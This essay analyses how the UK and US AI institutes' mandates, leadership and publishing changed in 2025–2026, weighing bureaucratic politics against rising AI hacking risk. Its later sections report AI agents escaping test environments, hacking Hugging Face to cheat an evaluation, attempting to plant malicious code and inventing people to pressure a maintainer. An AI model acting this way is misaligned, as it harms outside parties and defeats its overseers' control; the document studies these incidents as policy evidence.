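Outside supporters had little visible effect. By September 2026, some in Parliament were concerned about loss of control, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government declined. The lawmakers were asking for a law rather than defending the institute's work, though they might do that one day.

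Reputation is the hardest force to assess. Wilson advised agencies to avoid work that had already hurt them, and in 2026 the institute had good reason to follow that advice. During one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, then published an account of its new security measures and an investigation of why the model had behaved that way. That openness may have protected its reputation, and Burnham was relying on its judgement a month later. But Carpenter's theory concerns disagreements between an agency and its superiors, and none became public in Britain. Ministers told the institute not to work on bias or freedom of speech, subjects on which it had published almost nothing.

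## The US institute under three names, 2023 to 2026

One minister at a time directed Britain's AI institute, and no dispute between minister and institute became public. During 2026, several senior officials and members of Congress wanted conflicting things from the American institute.

Its name, mandate, leaders, publications and testing changed at different times, so it helps to keep them apart.

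| When | Event | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute | Founding |
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Name |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan tells it to study Chinese models for propaganda | Mandate |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days and Chris Fall replaces him | Leadership |
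| May 2026 | A web page about testing agreements with three companies disappears | Publication |
| 2 June 2026 | An executive order gives tests of hacking ability to security agencies | Mandate |
| June 2026 | Officials halt its public reports on models | Publication |
| July 2026 | It publishes a joint assessment of a Chinese model with the UK institute, and Fall resigns | Publication, leadership |
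| By late October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" enters its name | Name |
| October and November 2026 | The press reports closer supervision by the White House | Leadership |

Nothing in the table is an order to stop testing models.

### From safety to standards

The institute originated in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST lists guidelines, work on AI agents and joint tests with the UK institute among the US institute's early output.

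The institute kept evaluating models after Lutnick took "safety" out of its name, although many people expected its work to change too. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a move away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and global competition. Axios had also reported an expected pivot from safety to acceleration. In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. That month the institute also announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which suggests it had not given up on risk.

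The published evaluations did change. In late 2024 the institute reported on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluations from Trump's second term that members of Congress later cited all covered Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Most of the 40 or more evaluations were probably never published, so the published ones are a poor sample of what the staff tested.

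### Testing for Communist Party talking points

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute the task of studying Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted by Representative Ro Khanna in a letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The institute's staff would probably not have chosen this task. A slanted answer about Taiwan is an everyday problem of content and bias. It has little in common with a biological attack, and alignment researchers have no special skill in detecting it.

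Britain had excluded bias from its institute's remit five months earlier. The American task was easier politically because hardly anybody in Washington will defend the Chinese Communist Party's account of history. Testing American models for political bias would have addressed much the same harm, but Republicans and Democrats would have argued about what counts as neutral, and the companies would have objected. This fits Wilson's advice to avoid tasks that divide an agency's supporters. It also shows that a government can turn a kind of bias into a security matter by choosing whose bias to test.

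It is also good evidence that principals matter, since neither the staff's training nor the institute's first tasks pointed towards propaganda.

The institute may have dropped this task. In August 2026 Khanna complained that it had reportedly stopped publishing on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, which implies it had published on the subject before. The evaluators may have preferred hacking tests, as the theory about staff would predict, or the general halt to reports in June may have covered this work too. President Trump was also negotiating with Beijing that spring, which gave officials a reason to avoid accusing China of propaganda.

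The testing may not have stopped. Under the plan, the institute was to do the research but publish it only "as appropriate", so the staff could have kept testing without anyone outside the institute knowing. Khanna asked Lutnick whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda, so he evidently didn't know either.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. But Commerce said it picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork and training, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

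Both versions can be true if the White House objected and Commerce carried out the decision. The White House probably intervened, because Commerce had wanted Burns days earlier and gave no reason of its own for changing its mind.

His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted three months. In his letter, Khanna writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House "abruptly ousted" him. The evidence for resignation is better. In July a Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation in Axios' *Scoop*, and an official added that the appointment had always been temporary. That doesn't rule out private pressure, but nobody has described any.

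Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November ABC News reported that there still wasn't one.

Wood and Waterman found that appointments were the strongest way to steer an agency, but appointments at the US institute had no visible effect on what it tested. This may be partly because nobody stayed long enough. The White House also seems to have rejected Burns because of where he had worked, and there is no sign that it wanted his successor to run different tests. The theory predicts change when a principal installs a director with new priorities, and as far as outsiders can see, that hasn't happened at the institute.

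### An executive order that bypassed the institute

By the spring of 2026, advanced models had alarmed officials who had previously paid little attention to AI testing, and control of testing had become contested. An industry source quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* described a tug-of-war over whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the national security agencies.

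On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for tests of hacking risks, military misuse and other security flaws. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the web page about the agreements was gone by the following Monday. A source told Axios that officials had ordered the institute's staff to take it down and had given no reason. The Next Web cautioned that the deletion didn't prove the government had cancelled the agreements, and Transformer found that testing was still going on in July.

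Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which allowed the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft had reportedly given it 90.

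The order works as follows, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides which models have crossed it.
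4. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other "trusted partners".

The order never names the institute. It directs the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, so the institute's advice has to pass through its parent body. Commerce isn't on the list of officials the NSA director should consult before deciding on a particular model. The process covers only hacking, and the order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control.

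This was a serious loss of turf. Wilson told agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else performs. Testing unreleased models for the US government was such a task in 2024, but it stopped being one when Treasury and the NSA became interested. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The institute was too weak to resist because it had a tiny budget and a director on what Commerce later called a temporary appointment, while its rivals included a cabinet secretary and a large intelligence agency.

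The change is defensible, because the NSA has far more hacking experience than NIST and can handle secret methods that officials wouldn't want to show to outsiders. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

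A dispute later in June showed how little the institute's findings counted. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing. McCubbins and Schwartz would call this a fire alarm, in which an outside party alerts officials to a problem.

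The institute seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Commerce led the technical talks that followed. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also took part, and that one source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem needed.

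The order had also called for a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. When the White House announced one, named Gold Eagle, it didn't list the institute among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the institute as still having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Raman's two jobs may help the institute a little, because consultation under the order goes through the director of NIST, who has also run the institute since July.

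### What the halt stopped

About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The institute was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

Yet within days of the release of the model Kimi K3 on 16 July, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on NIST's website. They found that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, the leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide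 margin*. According to Khanna's letter, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

So the halt was not a complete ban, and the July report had three features that may have made it acceptable.

- The model was Chinese, so the findings embarrassed no American company.
- The UK institute was a partner. The AI Security Institute had already announced that it would test Kimi K3 once anyone could download it, so silence in Washington would not have kept the subject quiet.
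- The result suited the administration. Lutnick publicised it as evidence that American companies still led.

A single exception can't show which of these mattered. Another institute report on a Chinese model, published without a British partner, would make the second explanation less likely. A critical report on an American model would count against the first.

The institute has mostly stopped publishing evaluations of named models, but some of its other work still comes out. ABC News was therefore too broad in November when it described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. DualChem, the chemistry test, came out through Scale AI in October, and NIST released its draft guide on measuring uplift in November. The institute apparently still shares its methods, and it lets a private partner publish scores.

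The pause has also lasted longer than its stated purpose suggests. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they finished it at about that time. They then kept it private, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unreleased. The reports hadn't resumed by November. The pause looks increasingly like a lasting policy, though the government may consider the order still only partly in effect.

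Secrecy makes these theories harder to test. Before June, outsiders could see a fraction of the institute's evaluations. Now they can see almost none, so the claim that testing continues is based on a few anonymous sources and on what officials planned in June. The institute could have dropped a whole subject since then without anyone outside government noticing.

### What members of Congress asked for

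Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was the first to object in writing. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the institute continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to publish its research. He valued the institute's reports because companies and outside researchers could build on them, and because they had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

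Budd sent only a copy to Lutnick, the institute's formal superior. The Information later reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios in about April to manage the institute with him. If so, Lutnick was perhaps no longer the person to ask by June, which would explain why he received only a copy.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked Lutnick to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted page and the halt. He also asked how the department would deal with the dangers of Kimi K3, which had by then escaped from another tester's closed environment and reached the internet. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

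Both men wanted the institute to publish more about Chinese models, but they focused on different risks. Budd wrote about hacking and security flaws, so the institute could follow him and continue much as before. Khanna wrote mainly about propaganda and censorship, which the institute's evaluators know less about, and it would have to put more people on that work to follow him.

Neither letter had much visible effect. Three months after Khanna's, the institute still had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its reports on models.

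A House bill that would put the institute into statute might achieve more. The science committee voted unanimously for the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. According to Transformer, the amendment also faced a House procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

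Even $20 million would be a large increase. Published figures for the current budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News uses the appropriation from Congress, which is up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer counts about $15 million because it adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News therefore reports that the British budget is eight times as large, while Transformer reports almost six times. These ratios imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and just under $90 million.

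The loan is worth less to the institute than the same amount of regular funding, because a director can't sensibly hire permanent staff with money that runs out in two years.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some members of the committee had discussed the Departments of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not welcome findings that slow companies down. Moving to any of these departments would probably affect which tasks the institute chooses. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it would presumably encourage work on weapons.

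A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further by authorising $100 million and having the institute license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Some of the institute's evaluators would then become supervisors of other people's evaluations. The auditing companies would need its licences to do business, so the institute would gain a constituency with a direct financial interest in its survival.

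A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but it might not have prevented the events of June. An official can halt a statutory agency's reports just as easily, unless the law requires the agency to publish them.

### Closer to the White House

In the autumn, the institute got another name and a different line of command. The new name followed Trump's September order on terminology, and other parts of NIST also changed their vocabulary. By 30 September, a day after the order, NIST had revised an old web page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still describes testing, evaluation and standards.

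The line of command matters more. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Four weeks later ABC News described an informal reporting line, which may be the same arrangement or may have replaced the planned move. Neither account establishes whether the three officials moved.

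Trump had meanwhile announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. With an intelligence chief coordinating policy, the institute will probably face more pressure to work on security and keep its results secret.

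An obvious new task for the institute is checking whether AI companies comply with a voluntary safety pact. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact, and ABC News noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would check compliance. The institute has the skills to do this, but by November nobody had publicly assigned it the task.

### Who got what they wanted

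| Who | What they wanted | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House officials | A director without ties to Anthropic | Burns left within days |
| Cairncross | No public reports while the order took effect | Reports on American models stopped |
| Bessent | A prominent part for the Treasury in AI security | The order gave the Treasury a leading role |
| Budd | More published research | One joint report, on Kimi K3 |
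| Khanna | Tests of Chinese models for propaganda, and a permanent director | No permanent director, and no public sign of the tests |
| House science committee | A statute and more money | A committee vote, but still a $10 million appropriation |

People inside the executive branch got results in days or weeks, while members of Congress achieved little after months, even with support from both parties and a unanimous vote. Howell and Lewis's work on presidential agencies would suggest this difference. The White House removed a director and stopped the reports without a vote, whereas Congress has to pass a law.

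The executive officials also disagreed among themselves. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios. Such disagreement can free an agency, but the US institute lost much of its freedom to publish while apparently keeping its freedom to test. The reason seems to be that the two activities need different kinds of permission. Any one of several officials can block a public report. Internal testing doesn't need new approval each time, and none of the rivals seems to have wanted it stopped.

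Testing reportedly continued through three changes of leadership, and Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026. This seems consistent with theories that staff and culture shape an agency's work, but it is weak evidence for them because no principal is known to have told the staff to stop. A stronger test would be whether the institute has kept studying loss of control, which its official examples of risk leave out, but outsiders can't tell now that the reports have stopped.

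In June, Senator Budd, a unanimous House committee and OpenAI all wanted a stronger institute, but they did not get its reports restored. When the Bush administration ended FEMA's Project Impact in 2001, Seattle's mayor could defend the programme by pointing to how little damage an earthquake had done. Budd could only argue that research papers were useful, and few voters would have noticed that they were gone.

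Competition with other agencies over turf may yet change the institute's tasks more than any change of name has. If the NSA takes over the important tests for hacking, the institute will have a reason to specialise where it has less competition, such as in chemistry, biology or methods of measurement. The choice of chemistry for DualChem would fit this, though the government may have made that choice before the order. The Kimi K3 report, which was entirely about hacking, shows that the institute hadn't left that field by July. Its next few publications should give a better idea of whether it is specialising elsewhere, if the White House allows their release.

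## Whether the risks changed rather than the agencies

The institutes may have turned to security because the danger had visibly grown, in which case no theory of bureaucracy is needed to explain the change. AI models became much better at hacking during 2025 and 2026, and some of them attacked real computer systems without anyone telling them to. If the institutes were responding to that danger, they would have done much the same with different staff, ministers or supporters.

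If this explanation is right, the danger should have become visible before governments changed their institutes' mandates. Governments that faced the same models should also have made roughly the same choices.

### How fast hacking ability grew

The UK institute has measured how fast AI models' hacking ability is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines the length of a hacking task as the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task each model could complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. By February 2026, the institute's researchers estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from their earlier estimate of 8 months. At that rate, it grows about sixfold in a year.

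The estimate is rough, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and experts guessed many of the task lengths. But leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and other groups' figures are similar. Tests by METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, from a study that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, did with ten security professionals.

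Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and it beat the trend. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

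### The alarm over Mythos and the runaway agents

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The UK institute published its test results six days later. Two days after that, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis cited the results in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), and urged company boards to discuss hacking at their next meeting.

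The alarm depended on more than what the model could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, but its launch caused no similar stir. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.5 took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first score. Officials may have been less surprised the second time. Anthropic had also presented its model as so dangerous that it was starting a programme worth more than $100 million to protect critical software.

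In July, the danger went beyond test scores. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation.

A week later the UK institute found that agents in one of its own hacking tests had attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters, so they had not escaped.

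By the autumn, many Americans were worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though people worried more about others using it to do harm. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people were also worried about their jobs, so an institute that simply followed public opinion would spend a good deal of time on employment.

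### How events move governments

A focusing event, in political science, is a disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's standard definition, from 1997, is fairly strict. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, it must cause harm or suggest that harm is possible, the harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

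The hacking of Hugging Face fits this definition quite well. The growth in hacking ability doesn't, because it was gradual and the UK institute had tracked it since 2023. Scholars call such statistics indicators. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue that there is no sharp line between indicators and events, since indicators that worsen quickly can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does. For each quarter from 1995 to 2020, they compared case counts for Covid-19, Ebola, SARS and two kinds of flu with the number of *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries. Covid-19 had a large effect on both, though experts had expected a pandemic.

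Attention doesn't guarantee policy change. School shootings get much attention but seldom produce new laws, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research which found that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of several events more often does. This suggests that the incidents of July 2026 mattered more because Mythos had already alarmed officials in April.

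Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they ignore small signs of trouble and leave most policies alone. When a problem finally gets their attention, they may make large changes quickly. A danger that grows steadily can therefore produce years of inaction followed by sudden action.

Public budgets show this pattern. Most barely change, but very large jumps are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined budget changes in many Western democracies and found that their sizes follow a power function, meaning that the share of changes larger than x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ for some number a. If a is 2, 1 in 25 of the changes above 10% would also be above 50%. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%,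 fewer than 1 in 500,000 would be.

The pattern held in both parliamentary and presidential systems, so it should apply to Britain and the United States. The exact curve is less certain. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper, co-written by Jones, which warns that a common way of identifying power functions on a graph is unreliable.

Neither institute's published budget has jumped in this way so far.

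### The dates

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The British government renames its institute and excludes bias from its work |
| April 2025 | Until this month, no model could complete an expert-level hacking task |
| June 2025 | The US government takes "safety" out of its institute's name |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | President Trump's order on testing for hacking; the US institute's public reports stop |
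| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | The UK institute discloses its own incident |
| September 2026 | Polls find widespread concern in the United States |

Both governments changed their institutes' direction before the alarming events, by almost 14 months in Britain and 10 in the United States, so Mythos, the runaway agents and the polls of 2026 can't have caused those changes.

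The explanation could still hold if officials saw the danger coming, which is plausible in Britain, where the institute was privately sharing its test results with the rest of government. But even if models' growing skill at hacking justified more work on hacking, it was no reason to rule out work on bias. Bias had not become less harmful, and the institute had published almost nothing on it, so there was little effort to move. In Washington, the change of president in January 2025 is a more obvious cause of the new name than anything a model did that spring.

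Changes in the risks explain later decisions better than earlier ones. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the release of Mythos as part of the motivation for Trump's June order, issued eight weeks later.

The explanation that the risks changed also fits what the UK institute published. The AI Security Institute's list of blog posts includes none mainly about hacking from the year after "security" entered its name, though its December 2025 trends report included some results on hacking. After 19 February 2026, it published nine such posts in about five months, as models became much more capable. The growth in the models' abilities explains that timing better than the new mandate does. At least two of the nine came before Mythos, so the institute was not just responding to the publicity.

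### The same models in London and Washington

Both governments became more concerned about hacking after Mythos, as one would expect if the danger was driving policy. They differed over who should test the models and how much to tell the public.

In Britain the work stayed with the institute, which published results naming Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and later GPT-6 Astra. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, used the Mythos test to promote the institute abroad. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying that many countries wanted to learn from it.

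Several parts of the US government tried to take over the testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the national cyber director's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies did the testing. Each side could use Mythos to argue for its preferred testers. The June order then favoured the Treasury and the security agencies, and the US institute stopped publishing reports on American models.

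The danger alone can't explain that choice of agencies. According to the Brennan Center, CISA, one of the agencies the order chose, had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response. But the Treasury's Bessent had spoken to the banks early, and Axios reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about how Mythos might affect the financial sector.

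Governments' own politics evidently shape how they respond to events. Secrecy could be a sensible response to danger, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker. But Britain had the same reason for secrecy and published anyway, and in July the US institute joined it in publishing an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In the American case, officials outside the institute shaped the response, so it is better evidence for theories about political control and turf than for theories about staff. The institute's researchers might have published just as much as their British colleagues if the White House had let them.

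### When a rare risk becomes a run of small incidents

Nobody has yet seen a catastrophic loss of control over AI, but small failures of control now happen often enough to be counted. In the UK institute's incident, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

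Small incidents give some information about large ones. Suppose there are 20 incidents a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The annual risk of a disaster is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If the number of incidents triples, the risk rises to almost 6%. But nobody can estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance well without having seen a disaster, and it may rise as models improve. AISI admits that in the British incident the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

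Once a rare risk produces frequent incidents, the theories predict different things.

| Explanation | What should happen as incidents multiply |
|---|---|
| Staff and culture | Institutes with alignment researchers carry on much as before; others start slowly |
| Political principals | Ministers press for action because real victims now complain |
| Measurable work | Institutes do more, since they can count incidents and compare models |
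| Constituencies | Companies that agents have attacked support the work; developers who fear blame may resist it |
| Reputation | An institute gains if its warnings come true and loses if it causes an incident |
| Growing danger alone | All governments increase this work by about the same amount |

The UK institute has done more. It published follow-up reports on an incident it had caused and, in September, a test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But because it had caused the incident, it had to repair its reputation as well as study the danger.

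The US government did less in public. Trump's order covers only hacking, and he later responded to the runaway agents by asking companies to police themselves. The US institute may be studying the problem, but its silence makes a fair comparison of the two impossible.

### What two countries can't settle

Britain and America differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate one reason why Britain published and America did not. The companies that make these models are based in America, which can restrict exports of the models, as it did in June 2026. Britain can't, so publishing a test may be its best way to influence a company. Britain's institute is also much better funded, and no rival agency has taken over its work.

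The two institutes may also stop seeing the same evidence. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month. If the institute publishes less next year, it could be because it lacks access to models, whatever its staff or ministers want.

Evidence from more countries would help test whether the risks changed rather than the agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The most useful comparison would be with an institute that had early access to Mythos but no new minister or mandate, because a shift in its focus to hacking would be hard to attribute to politics.
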